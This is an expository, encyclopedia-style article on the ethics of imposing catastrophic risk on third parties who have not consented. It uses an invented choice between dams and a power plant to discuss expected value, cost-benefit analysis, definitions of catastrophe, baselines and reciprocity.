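# The constraint against shifting catastrophic risk onto people who have not consented

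## The constraint in outline, with a worked example

The constraint against shifting catastrophic risk is the principle that a policy may not shift a risk of catastrophic harm onto third parties without their consent, however large its benefits to others. It belongs to the ethics of risk, the part of moral philosophy that deals with actions that might harm people. A third party is anyone who faces a policy's risk but took no part in choosing the policy. The principle matters most for things like dams, nuclear reactors and laboratories that hold dangerous germs, because the people an accident would kill are often not the people who made the decision, and sometimes they do not benefit from it.

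The constraint's main rival is a method that the British and American governments both use. They add up the good and bad effects of each policy, allow for how likely each effect is, and favour the policy with the best total. The constraint limits which policies they may choose from when using this method, but it does not replace the method.

### Risk, expected value and cost-benefit analysis

Here, "risk" means the probability of a harm, and the size of the harm is stated separately. In ordinary speech, a risk is a bad event that may or may not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) lists several more technical meanings, two of which are easy to confuse. One is the probability of the event, from 0 (it cannot happen) to 1 (it certainly will). The other is that probability multiplied by how bad the event would be, often measured in deaths. The second meaning entered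 risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report on nuclear power, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. It is unhelpful for the constraint because multiplying hides the difference between a small chance of a disaster and a large chance of a single death.

The multiplied figure is one case of an expected value. To find the expected value of a policy, list its possible outcomes, give each a value, multiply each value by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. With three outcomes:

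expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃

The p's are the probabilities, which sum to 1, and the v's are the values. A medical programme with a 50% chance of saving 100 lives, a 30% chance of saving 20 and a 20% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 50 + 6 + 0 = 56 lives. This is the average over many programmes like it, though no single one will save exactly 56.

That averaging is the usual argument for deciding by expected value. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) illustrates it with seat belts. Suppose a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Accidents are so numerous that luck evens out, so a government that picks the lower expected number can be fairly sure of getting fewer actual deaths. The argument weakens as events become rarer. Hansson contrasts the seat belt case with a choice between a 0.001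 chance of killing fifty people and a 0.1 chance of killing one. The first has the lower expected number of deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but if the choice comes up only once, nobody can know in advance which option will kill fewer. A government can recover some of the averaging by treating many such choices as a bundle, but Hansson points out that no bundle is large enough to average out a nuclear war.

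Cost-benefit analysis applies the same kind of arithmetic to public decisions, with money as the common unit. British departments must follow the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant spending. It tells officials to estimate each option's benefits and costs to society in pounds, give less weight to those that arrive later, and subtract the costs from the benefits. The result is the option's net present social value. If an effect is uncertain, officials may use its expected value.

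Deaths come into the sum through the "value per statistical life". Lisa Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, explains it as a measure of what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, then together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, and $10 million is the value per statistical life. Robinson's real example is the American limit on fine particles in the air. The US Environmental Protection Agency expected it to avert 2,000 or more deaths in 2032, at a cost of about $590 million and with benefits of over $22 billion. (In early 2026 the agency announced that it would stop putting a money value on benefits of this kind. Robinson objects that people will read the missing figure as zero.)

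A total of this sort leaves out who gains and who bears the risk. Hansson imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose total benefits to Swedes outweigh its total health risks. The neighbours bear all of the health risk but receive only a small share of the benefits. The UK government does ask officials to examine how costs, benefits and risks fall on different groups, but their findings are only one part of an overall judgement, so a large enough total can still outweigh them.

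### Constraints and objectives

An objective is the quantity that a decision-maker tries to make as large as possible. A constraint is a condition that an option must meet to be eligible. A family looking for a house may want as much space as it can get (the objective) for no more than £300,000 (the constraint). The constraint rules out a £2 million mansion, however much space it has. The options that meet the constraint make up the admissible set, and the decision-maker uses the objective to rank only those.

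British appraisal already works in these two stages. Officials may first rate the options green, amber or red against a proposal's "critical success factors", and they reject the red ones without further study. Only the shortlist gets a full cost-benefit analysis. In the UK government's example of a programme to build roads between five cities, officials reject the plan to link all five at the first stage, before anyone has quantified its benefits. That stage removes options that miss the government's aims or that it cannot afford. The constraint on catastrophic risk would use the same procedure but test what a policy does to people who have not agreed to it.

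*A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) is a guide to deciding by expected utility, which is expected value with a number for how good or bad each outcome is. Yet, like philosophers who are suspicious of expected value, it warns that a positive result does not automatically justify going ahead when some individuals will be harmed. Its conditions include informed consent from those individuals and the absence of a safer alternative. A constraint on risk could also use a test other than consent. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes one based on repair, under which it is wrong to impose a risk of a reparable harm greater than anyone could realistically repair.

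### Five policies for one region

This section and the later ones use an invented example. A region of 1,000,000 people has to choose one of five policies, all of which cost the same amount of money. "Lives saved" means lives saved compared with doing nothing, before subtracting any deaths the policy causes. The chances of death cover the policy's whole lifetime.

| Policy | Lives saved | Who faces the added risk | Each person's chance of death | Did they agree? | Expected deaths | Net expected lives saved |
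|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 0 | Nobody | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| B: large dam | 400 | 10,000 people in a downstream town that gets none of the water | 1 in 100, all at once | No | 100 | 300 |
| C: smaller dam above the same town | 250 | The same 10,000 people | 1 in 10,000, all at once | No | 1 | 249 |
| D: dam above a suburb that gets the water | 350 | 10,000 people in the suburb | 1 in 100, all at once | Yes, all of them, for payment | 100 | 250 |
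| E: power plant | 390 | All 1,000,000 residents, who get the power | 1 in 10,000, from pollution, in scattered cases | No | 100 | 290 |

Expected deaths are the number of people at risk multiplied by each person's chance of death. For B that is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, so the expected net gain is 400 − 100 = 300 lives. Calculating from the possible outcomes gives the same answer. The dam has a 99% chance of holding, which leaves the region 400 lives better off, and a 1% chance of failing, which leaves the region, including the town, 9,600 lives worse off. The expected value is 0.99 × 400 − 0.01 × 9,600 = 396 − 96 = 300.

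A government that maximises expected lives saved therefore builds the large dam. The full ranking is B (300), E (290), D (250), C (249), A (0). Cost-benefit analysis gives the same order if these deaths are the only effects that differ, because it multiplies each net figure by the same value per statistical life.

Policies B, D and E have the same expected number of deaths, but they would be very different to live through. If the deaths from the power plant's pollution are independent of one another, the total will almost certainly be near 100, with roughly a 95% chance of falling between 80 and 120. B and D, by contrast, would each kill either nobody or 10,000 people.

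The constraint applies before officials compare these totals. B adds a 1% chance of death for everyone in a town, and a single accident would kill the whole town. The town gets no water from the dam, and nobody there has agreed to the risk. Officials would therefore exclude B without weighing its net figure of 300. B would still be inadmissible if the large dam saved 4,000 lives instead of 400, which would raise its net figure to 3,900, more than thirteen times the runner-up's.

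A constraint differs from a heavy penalty, which large enough benefits can always outweigh. Suppose the government kept its objective but counted every death among people who had not agreed as three deaths. B's score would fall to 400 − 300 = 100, behind both C and D, and the town would seem protected. But if B saved 4,000 lives, it would score 3,700 and easily rank first, despite the risk to the town.

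How much the region loses by obeying the constraint depends on which policies besides B it rules out. If it rules out only B, the best remaining policy is E, and the loss is 10 expected lives. If it also rules out E, the best is D, and the loss is 50. If D's agreement turned out to be worthless as well, C would be left, at a loss of 51. Without C, the region would do nothing and lose all 300. People who find the constraint attractive when the loss is 10 expected lives may well not when it is 300.

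Real dams raise a similar issue. The World Commission on Dams, an independent body that reviewed large dams around the world, found in *Dams and Development* (2000) that the groups who bear the costs and risks of these projects are often not the ones who get the water and electricity. It distinguished "voluntary risk takers", such as companies that demand higher returns for taking a risk, from "involuntary risk bearers", such as people whom a project will displace. It said that a "balance sheet" of total costs and benefits was not an adequate basis for decisions, and that a decision to build must not sacrifice the rights of any affected group "at the outset". These cases only partly match the invented region, because the Commission was mainly concerned with lost homes, land and livelihoods rather than with dams that burst, and it usually recommended negotiation rather than a flat prohibition.

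### Four notions still to define

The one-sentence principle deals firmly with B. How it deals with the other policies depends on what its terms mean.

The word "catastrophic" is there because a ban on every imposed risk would be unworkable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, driving a car slightly raises the chance of death for everyone else in town. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, therefore divides risks into those whose general permission would do too much damage to people's well-being and those whose general prohibition would do too much damage to people's freedom to act. But "catastrophic" can be defined in more than one way. If the test is the loss to a single person, death surely qualifies, and E is open to the same complaint as B. If the test is the size of a single event, the constraint does not rule out E, because E's deaths come one at a time. C threatens the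 same disaster as B at a hundredth of the probability. The sentence as worded sets no minimum probability, so it rules out C as well as B, though a formal version could set one.

Saying that risk has been shifted onto someone requires a baseline from which to measure the added risk. In the example, the baseline is doing nothing, and the town starts out safe. If the town already stood below a crumbling dam with a 5% chance of collapse, replacing that dam with B would cut the town's risk by four-fifths, and it would be odd to say the region was shifting risk onto the town.

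Hansson developed a scheme for identifying who faces a risk, who benefits from it and who decides, which makes third parties easier to pick out. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies the scheme to a type of blockchain network, highlights two combinations. In the first, people decide and benefit without matching exposure to the risk, which encourages risk-taking. In the second, people are exposed but have neither a benefit nor a say. The town below B and C is in the second position. The residents in E also have no say, so they too are third parties, but they do get the electricity. That benefit may or may not weaken their complaint, but it doesn't mean anyone asked them.

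Apart from the water they receive, only consent distinguishes the people below D from third parties with a complaint as strong as the town's. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (*Cato Journal*, 1982) includes dams among its examples and opens with the question of when someone has "imposed" a risk of injury on another person and when that person has "accepted" it. The table stipulates acceptance in D, where all 10,000 residents took the money. If just one had refused, the literal wording of the principle would give that person a veto over a dam that saves 350 lives.

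## Which risks count as catastrophic

Policies B and E each have 100 expected deaths, but B risks a single flood that would kill a whole town, while E's pollution would kill people one at a time. The meaning of "catastrophic" determines whether the constraint excludes both policies, one or neither. Writers on risk use the word for the ruin of one person's life, an event that kills many people at once, a loss from which a society cannot recover, and human extinction.

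### Four meanings

A toddler's death is normally a catastrophe for a parent but not for society, as Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk*. The philosopher Martin Peterson's definition, which Stefánsson discusses, allows for this difference. Each outcome gets a number for how good or bad it is from the point of view of some person or group, and it is catastrophic for them if that number is at or below a chosen threshold. If death is below the threshold, B, C and E all impose catastrophic risks, though each person's chance of dying is a hundred times higher under B than under C or E. A government could decide to ignore individual chances below 1 in 1,000, which would rule out B but allow C and E.

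More often the word refers to many deaths at once. In 2000 a train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people, and Austria held two days of national mourning for what the regional governor called a catastrophe. Road accidents in Austria killed 552 people in 2010, but as Stefánsson remarks, few would call that a catastrophe. The American judge Richard Posner requires a catastrophe to be a harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) rank risks with the same expected number of deaths by how widely the possible death tolls are spread, without drawing a line between catastrophes and ordinary accidents. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney had earlier used a simpler version, in which the risk with the larger possible toll is more catastrophic. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths (B) is therefore more catastrophic than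 100 certain deaths, which is very nearly what E is.

E may still count as a catastrophic risk, however. Stefánsson points out that if a higher speed limit led to 155 extra road deaths over four months, people might view them as a single outcome because a single decision caused them. The deaths in E also come from a single decision. If the threshold were 50 deaths per policy instead of 50 per accident, E would be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, while B would have only a 1% chance of causing one.

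Some writers care more about whether a society can recover. *Catastrophical Risk* (2002) defines its subject as a low-probability event that can bring "major and typically irreversible losses", and gives global environmental problems as examples. By this test, B threatens a catastrophe for the town, which would cease to exist, but perhaps not for the region, which would lose 1% of its people. E kills 1 resident in 10,000 but destroys no community. A policy could also be catastrophic in this sense without killing anyone. The loss of homes and land that worried the World Commission on Dams might qualify.

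The narrowest use of "catastrophic" covers only human extinction. Rheinberger and Treich report that Posner tried to put a price on extinction by multiplying a future population of 12 billion by $28 million per life, a figure he set high to reflect the horror of extinction. The total was $336 quadrillion. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the view that even this is much too low. A constraint that covered only extinction would permit B, E and every other ordinary dam and power plant.

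### Whether it matters that people die together

Stefánsson imagines a remote village that has two doctors and would struggle to attract new ones. Under one option, exactly one doctor will die. Under the other, there is a 50% chance that both die and a 50% chance that neither does. Each option has one expected death, but only the second could leave the village with no doctor. The American President and Vice President fly separately for a similar reason. If each flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, flying together gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing both. Flying separately cuts that to 1 in a million, although it nearly doubles the chance of losing at least one.

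The flood in B would do the same kind of damage on a larger scale. It would kill the town's doctors along with their patients, and the neighbours who might have pulled survivors out of the water. Nobody would be left to rebuild the town or to receive compensation. If pollution killed 100 people across the region, hospitals and employers would keep operating, and the government could at least pay the bereaved families.

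The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks such effects should change how governments set priorities. Rheinberger and Treich quote his comparison of three problems that each have 200 expected deaths: a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400 deaths, and 200 certain deaths. Sunstein would deal with the first before the others, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

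Yet risking death together is sometimes better than risking it separately. Rheinberger and Treich also quote the economist Thomas Schelling on a family of four who must fly and know that one of the four available aircraft is defective, but not which one. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of dying whether they fly together or separately. If they split up, one will certainly die and three will grieve. If they fly together, they will probably all live, and if they don't, none will be left to grieve.

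The usual reply to people who give extra weight to large disasters is that each victim loses the same however many others die. Someone who drowns with 9,999 neighbours loses no more than someone who dies alone of lung disease. Officials can also count a disaster's further effects. If the destruction of the town would cause 1,000 more deaths elsewhere because the region had relied on its hospital, B's expected deaths would rise from 100 to 110, but the case for putting B in a special category would be no stronger. The reply works well for the village doctors, since the patients who die for lack of treatment are additional victims. It is less convincing about the end of a whole community or of humanity, where part of the alleged loss is not a loss to any particular victim.

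Most people seem not to share Sunstein's priorities. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 survey results on choices of this kind. In 13, people leaned towards accepting the risk of a large disaster to avoid smaller or more frequent losses, in 3 they leaned the other way, and 3 were mixed. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Such answers are weak evidence about ethics. The choices were hypothetical, most concerned fewer than 1,000 people, and one explanation that Rheinberger and Treich discuss is that people may be numb to large numbers, unable to feel how much worse 20,000 deaths are than 5,000.

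### Keeney's result

Sharing the risk more equally would make B less unfair, but Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this aim conflicts with avoiding catastrophes. The conflict appears even with two people whose risks are independent, meaning that the death of one doesn't change the other's chance of dying. In each row below, the two chances of death add up to 1, so the expected number of deaths is also 1.

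| Ann's chance of death | Bob's chance of death | Nobody dies | Exactly one dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The chance that both die is Ann's chance of dying multiplied by Bob's. If the sum of their chances is fixed, this product is largest when the chances are equal, so the fairest division of the risk also makes it most likely that both die.

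A little algebra shows why no way of scoring death tolls can satisfy both aims. Let d₁ be the badness of one death and d₂ the badness of two, with no deaths scored as 0. Someone who prefers the equal split to Ann's certain death must hold that

0.5d₁ + 0.25d₂ < d₁, and therefore d₂ < 2d₁.

Two deaths must be less than twice as bad as one. Now take someone who is averse to catastrophes, and so prefers one certain death to a 50% chance of two. That person must hold that

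d₁ < 0.5d₂, and therefore d₂ > 2d₁.

Nobody can consistently prefer fairness and also be averse to catastrophe. A government that counts expected deaths treats two deaths as exactly twice as bad as one (d₂ = 2d₁), so it is indifferent to both.

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, put a choice of this kind to the public. As Rheinberger and Treich describe the study, people could either sacrifice one unidentified member of a group of 100 or let all 100 face independent 1 in 100 risks of death, which leaves a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 people, 100 chose the sacrifice. In a later replication, 42 of 53 preferred to share the risk.

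Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent, and *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018) argues that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies, each has a 50% chance and they cannot both die, so the risk is equal and there is no catastrophe. Equalizing risk and avoiding catastrophe are also compatible in the invented region. Replacing B with E would divide the same 100 expected deaths among a hundred times as many people and remove the chance of 10,000 deaths at once. It would serve both aims because the risks in B are not independent, since one flood would kill everybody in the town.

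Even where the conflict arises, it may be slight. A government could fix E's death toll at 100 by choosing which 100 residents die and protecting everyone else. That would be less catastrophic than E in Keeney's sense, because E's toll can vary. But E has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing more than 150 people, and hardly anyone would choose 100 victims to eliminate that chance.

### Shue's argument about climate change

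In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015), the philosopher Henry Shue uses the possibility of catastrophe to argue for rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. He argues that people must act promptly against a danger that meets three criteria, taken from the earlier *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*. The possible losses must be massive. Their likelihood must pass a threshold, which means that scientists understand how the losses would happen and can see the necessary conditions building up. Prevention must not cost too much. This duty holds even if the probability is unknown, because an unknown probability isn't necessarily small.

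Delay is dangerous because the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster. Shue's example is the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, did not consider the ice sheet likely to collapse in this century. Shue reads research from 2014 as showing that the collapse had already become irreversible, though it would probably take 200 to 300 years.

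Shue (2018), in *Mitigation gambles*, adapts an argument from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. Rawls concluded that they should use "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He did not think maximin sensible in general. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) explain in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that it suits a choice between two well-defined options when nobody can estimate the probabilities or reverse the choice later, and only one option has an intolerable worst outcome. Shue sees the same features in the choice between fast and slow cuts in emissions. Slow cuts, with a plan to remove carbon dioxide from the air later, could let the climate pass points of no return in the meantime.

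Rawls's choosers protect themselves, but with climate change the present generation pays to prevent a catastrophe that later generations would face. Shue therefore regards cutting emissions slowly as exploiting future people. His view comes close to the constraint, with future generations as the third parties whom nobody can ask for consent. But Shue requires action only when prevention is affordable, a condition that the constraint as worded so far does not include.

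Steigleder and colleagues accept that climate change is dangerous and that governments must limit it. They object that the choice is nothing like the one Rawls described, since no single person or body makes it. A government that cuts emissions quickly may lose office to one that does nothing, or see its industries move abroad. Fast cuts are also not a well-defined option, because nobody knows in enough detail how a carbon-free world economy would work. Making materials such as steel, cement, plastics and ammonia produces 31% of annual greenhouse gas emissions, compared with 27% for electricity, and fertiliser made from ammonia helps to feed billions of people.

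Steigleder and colleagues also argue that fast emissions cuts carry catastrophic risks. If poor countries cannot get enough energy to develop, billions of people may stay poor. Burning coal to build industry and infrastructure may be the safest way for a single poor country to prepare for a warmer climate, but it would be disastrous if every poor country did so. They conclude that governments have to weigh one possible catastrophe against another. They say that much of this criticism applies to their own earlier work.

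Steigleder and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Eugen Pissarskoi, who agrees that both options could end in catastrophe but still recommends drastic action. Pissarskoi would return greenhouse gases to their pre-industrial level, even though this would use so much land and water that it could cause food shortages and war. He thinks people can control social conflicts better than a runaway climate. Steigleder and colleagues doubt this, because they think it may prove easier to cool the planet artificially than to stop a widespread conflict.

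Part of the disagreement with Shue is about facts, above all how soon poor countries could manage without fossil fuels and at what cost. Shue notes that other energy sources are quickly becoming competitive on price in countries such as India, while Steigleder and colleagues think the necessary technology does not yet exist. They also use "catastrophe" differently. If it means the end of civilisation, continued poverty does not qualify, and Shue can still say that only slow cuts risk a catastrophe. If it includes the ruin of individual lives, fast cuts risk one too. A constraint against catastrophic risk in this broader sense might then rule out everything a government could do, a problem that arises well beyond climate policy.

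### What a definition has to fix

A usable definition of catastrophic risk must first specify how severe the harm has to be. Death clearly qualifies, but permanent disability and the loss of a home are harder to classify, and Peterson's definition leaves the threshold to whoever applies it. Wherever the threshold lies, two almost equally bad outcomes can fall on either side of it, so that only the slightly worse one counts as catastrophic. This is a familiar problem with sharp cut-offs.

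The number of people can be measured as a total or as a share of a population. Ten thousand deaths would be 1% of the region's population but everyone in the town, and two deaths could be a catastrophe for a village if the dead were its only doctors. Regulators who set numerical limits for large accidents generally use totals. The definition must also specify whether to count deaths per accident or per policy, since E's classification depends on that choice.

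A limit on deaths also needs a time span. The deaths at Kaprun came in one day, those in E will come over the lifetime of a power plant, and the West Antarctic ice may take centuries to raise the sea. A limit of 50 deaths in any one week would never cover E, but a limit of 50 over the plant's lifetime almost certainly would. A short period also leaves out the slow, irreversible losses that most concern Shue.

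How strong the evidence must be may be the hardest question to settle. Researchers disagree even about well-studied dangers. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes a dispute over whether climate change threatens civilisation or would be fairly mild, and argues that some earlier work understated the case for concern. Keeney's definition requires exact probabilities, so, as Stefánsson objects, it cannot classify the risks of geoengineering or artificial intelligence, which people commonly call catastrophic. At the other extreme, Pissarskoi takes seriously possibilities that nobody has verified or refuted. Shue's standard falls in between. If nobody could put a figure on the chance that the dam in B will burst, Keeney's definition could not classify the risk. By Shue's standard, the risk would count once engineers understood how such dams fail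 and could see the cracks forming.

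## What it is to shift a risk onto someone else

A climber who attempts a dangerous mountain alone faces a catastrophic risk, but nobody has shifted it onto them. To shift a risk is to make a choice that raises another person's chance of harm above a baseline, for the sake of a gain that goes elsewhere. The size of the shift is a subtraction:

added risk = chance of harm under the policy − chance of harm in the baseline

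For each person in the town below B, this is 0.01 − 0 = 0.01.

The person who shifts a risk onto someone else need not be the one who gains. Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, imagines someone who blows down a neighbour's front door with explosives to save a third person's life, with a small chance of starting a fire that destroys the house. The neighbour bears the risk, and the rescuer gains nothing. But if the gain goes to the person at risk, no risk has been shifted. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation for the patient's own good may do wrong by not asking first, but doesn't make the patient bear a risk for anyone else's benefit.

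### Similar cases

Taking a risk oneself is the easiest case to distinguish from shifting a risk onto someone else, although few risks fall only on the person who takes them. If a climber expects a rescue team to come out in a storm, the team bears part of the risk.

Redirecting a danger is harder to classify. Suppose a flood is heading for a city and engineers open a levee so that the water covers farmland instead. They did not create the flood, and they may reduce the total damage. Many philosophers think redirecting a danger, such as steering a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, is easier to justify than creating a new danger. But the engineers still raise the farmers' risk for the city's benefit, so they are shifting risk. This is a more literal shift than B, where the danger did not exist until the region built the dam.

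Failing to prevent a danger usually does not count as shifting a risk onto someone else. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, compares pushing a boulder down a hill, where it may or may not roll over someone, with failing to stop a boulder that is already rolling. Unruh holds that the reason against pushing is stronger even if the victim's chance of death is the same in both cases, however high or low that chance is. The principle does not specify how much stronger the reason is.

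People also exchange risks. Each driver on a road endangers the others for a private gain, but accepts a similar danger from them in return.

### Three baselines

The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on a policy. Suppose again that the town stands below a crumbling dam with a 5% chance of collapse. The regional government built that dam decades ago and now replaces it with dam B, which has a 1% chance of collapse. The law entitles people downstream to a dam with no more than a 0.1% chance of failing.

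| Baseline | Chance of a flood in the baseline | Change under B | Does the government shift risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | 5% | Down 4 percentage points | No |
| What would happen if the government had never built there | 0% | Up 1 percentage point | Yes |
| What the town is entitled to | 0.1% | Up 0.9 percentage points | Yes |

The status quo is the simplest baseline because officials can measure it, but using it rewards neglect. A government could let a dam decay for thirty years and then present a poor repair as a benefit to the town.

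Asking what would happen without the decision-maker avoids this, but "without the decision-maker" can mean different things. If the government had never existed, the town would have no dam above it. If the government disappeared today, the old dam would still be there, with nobody to repair it. This baseline also excuses a decision-maker when someone else would have done the same. If a private company would have built an identical dam in the government's place, the town's risk is 1% either way, so by this baseline the government has shifted no risk onto the town. The company could use the same excuse if it built the dam and the government would otherwise have done so.

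Entitlements fit the moral complaint best, because the town objects that it is less safe than it has a right to be. But this baseline needs an independent account of what people are entitled to. If the entitlement is just a right not to have catastrophic risks shifted onto them, the definition is circular. A legal standard avoids this circularity, but the law may be too lax, and the people who want the dam may have written it.

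American engineers had this argument in the 1920s. Edgar Jadwin, the army's Chief of Engineers, wanted to let extreme Mississippi floods spill through the Boeuf basin in Arkansas and Louisiana, where more than 50,000 people lived. According to an official history by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Jadwin thought the land was naturally subject to flooding, so the government would owe its owners nothing if it let nature take its course. The Mississippi River Commission, the federal body in charge of the river, replied that levees already protected much of the land. One of those levees had closed the river's old outlet into the basin only in 1921. Jadwin was comparing his plan with the river as it had been before that levee, while the Commission was comparing it with the river as it was at the time.

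A reasonable compromise is to use the status quo as the baseline unless the decision-maker is responsible for the existing danger, and in that case to use people's entitlements. The choice of baseline makes no difference in the original example, because the town is safe now, would be safe if the government did nothing, and presumably has a right not to have a dangerous dam built above it.

### Whether doing nothing can shift a risk

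Policy A doesn't change anyone's risk, so it shifts no risk relative to the status quo. It also fails to save the 400 people whom B would save. If the people who would die without the dam have a right to the water, A leaves them with more risk than they would bear if that right were respected, and the town is safer as a result. Measured against that baseline, A shifts risk from the town onto them. The same question about which baseline to use arises when caution delays a technology that would save lives.

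Inaction looks much more like shifting when whoever fails to act is in charge of the danger. Suppose the government cuts the old dam's maintenance budget to lower taxes, and the chance of collapse climbs from 1% to 5%. Taxpayers gain and the town bears the added risk, even though nobody has done anything to damage the dam.

Unruh calls cases of this kind "letting oneself do harm". In one of them, someone has unwittingly put arsenic in a sugar jar, learns of the mistake, and can save either the people about to be poisoned or some strangers. Unruh thinks the poisoner should save the people about to be poisoned, even if the mistake was blameless, because people have a special obligation to those they have endangered. The reason to stop one's own earlier act from killing people is stronger than the reason to save strangers, but weaker than the reason not to kill in the first place. A government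 that neglects its own dam therefore bears more responsibility than one that fails to protect a town from a landslide.

### Hansson's three roles

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) allows that the same person can be exposed to a risk, benefit from it and make decisions about it. Where these roles combine in a troubling way, Hansson recommends asking how each person's risks compare with their benefits, who holds power and whose rights are at stake. Hansson intends this to supplement an ordinary risk analysis.

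The table applies the roles to the invented region, assuming that the officials who choose the policy live in neither the town nor the suburb.

| Policy | Group | Exposed? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | The town | Yes | No | No |
| B and C | Other residents | No | Yes | No |
| B and C | Officials | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | The suburb | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a refusal would have stopped the dam |
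| D | Officials | No | No | Yes |
| E | Residents | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | Officials | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The roles are the same in B and C, although B is a hundred times as likely to destroy the town. The roles show who could complain about a policy, but the strength of the complaint also depends on the probability and severity of the harm.

E is subtler because its residents both gain and lose. If the 390 lives it saves are spread evenly over a million people, the power plant lowers each resident's chance of death by 3.9 in 10,000, while its pollution raises it by 1 in 10,000. Everyone is safer, so E shifts no risk. But suppose all 390 are patients on home ventilators who need a reliable supply of electricity. Everyone else gets cheaper power and a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from the pollution, so E shifts a small risk from the patients onto their neighbours.

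The same arithmetic may justify D even if no one agrees to it. If all 350 people the dam saves live in the suburb, the dam lowers each resident's chance of death by 3.5 percentage points but also raises it by 1.

### Fletcher's test of reciprocity

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher distinguished the risks that people impose on each other from those that one side imposes on the other. He was writing about tort law, which deals with when one person must compensate another for an injury. Under his test, victims have a right to compensation when they are harmed by a "nonreciprocal" risk, one that is greater than the risks they impose in return and different in kind. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owner is liable for a collision unless someone was negligent. A plane also endangers the people in the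 houses below, who do nothing to endanger it, so its owner must pay if it crashes on them.

One of Fletcher's main cases is *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s that involved a different Fletcher. Water from a new reservoir broke through an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir's owner had every right to build it, and independent contractors were the negligent ones, but the owner still had to pay. Fletcher explains that the owner was liable because the miners posed no comparable danger to the reservoir. By his reasoning, the case should have gone the other way in textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs were common and neighbours would have threatened each other with floods.

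The test rests on the principle that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk. Fletcher contrasts this with a "paradigm of reasonableness", under which the victim gets no compensation if the risk's benefits outweighed its disadvantages. In a later note, *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) traced the first approach to Kant and the second to utilitarianism.

B is clearly nonreciprocal, since the town does nothing to endanger the rest of the region. E is close to reciprocal if everyone uses about the same amount of electricity, because each resident contributes about equally to the pollution that threatens the others. A household without electricity could object that it bears the risk without adding to the pollution, but a steelworks could not.

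But Fletcher's test would not stop the region from building B. Fletcher says that a breach of the right to equal security does not entitle the victim to a court order against the activity, because society may need to distribute risk unequally. The remedy is compensation after the harm, which works for a flooded coal mine. If B bursts, everyone with a claim to compensation will be dead, though relatives elsewhere might collect something. A defender of the constraint can therefore borrow Fletcher's account of which risks are unfair, but needs a separate argument for forbidding them in advance.

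Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the reciprocity test even for compensation, finding no compelling moral reason for it. Slavny argues that it matters more which party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. In B these considerations give the same result as reciprocity, since the region could choose another policy and the town gets no water. In D the suburb poses no danger to anyone in return, so its risk is as nonreciprocal as the town's, but it gets the water. If getting the water weakens the suburb's complaint, as it seems to, reciprocity cannot be the whole test.

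### Offsetting

Suppose the region builds B, which gives 10,000 people a 1% chance of death, and also repairs another of its dams, which lowers the risk to a different town of 10,000 from 2% to 1%. The expected number of deaths across the two towns stays the same. The government might claim that it has cancelled out the risk it created.

Unruh discusses two views of the duty not to harm, which give different answers. If the duty is to minimize the total harm one does over time, the repair makes up for the new dam, because deaths from either dam would be the government's doing. If the duty is to do no harm now, building B counts against the government whatever it repairs. Unruh argues that both views have trouble with offsetting, and proposes that people have a separate reason, for each possible victim, not to do something that might harm that victim. The people below B can then fairly object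 that a repair somewhere else does nothing for them.

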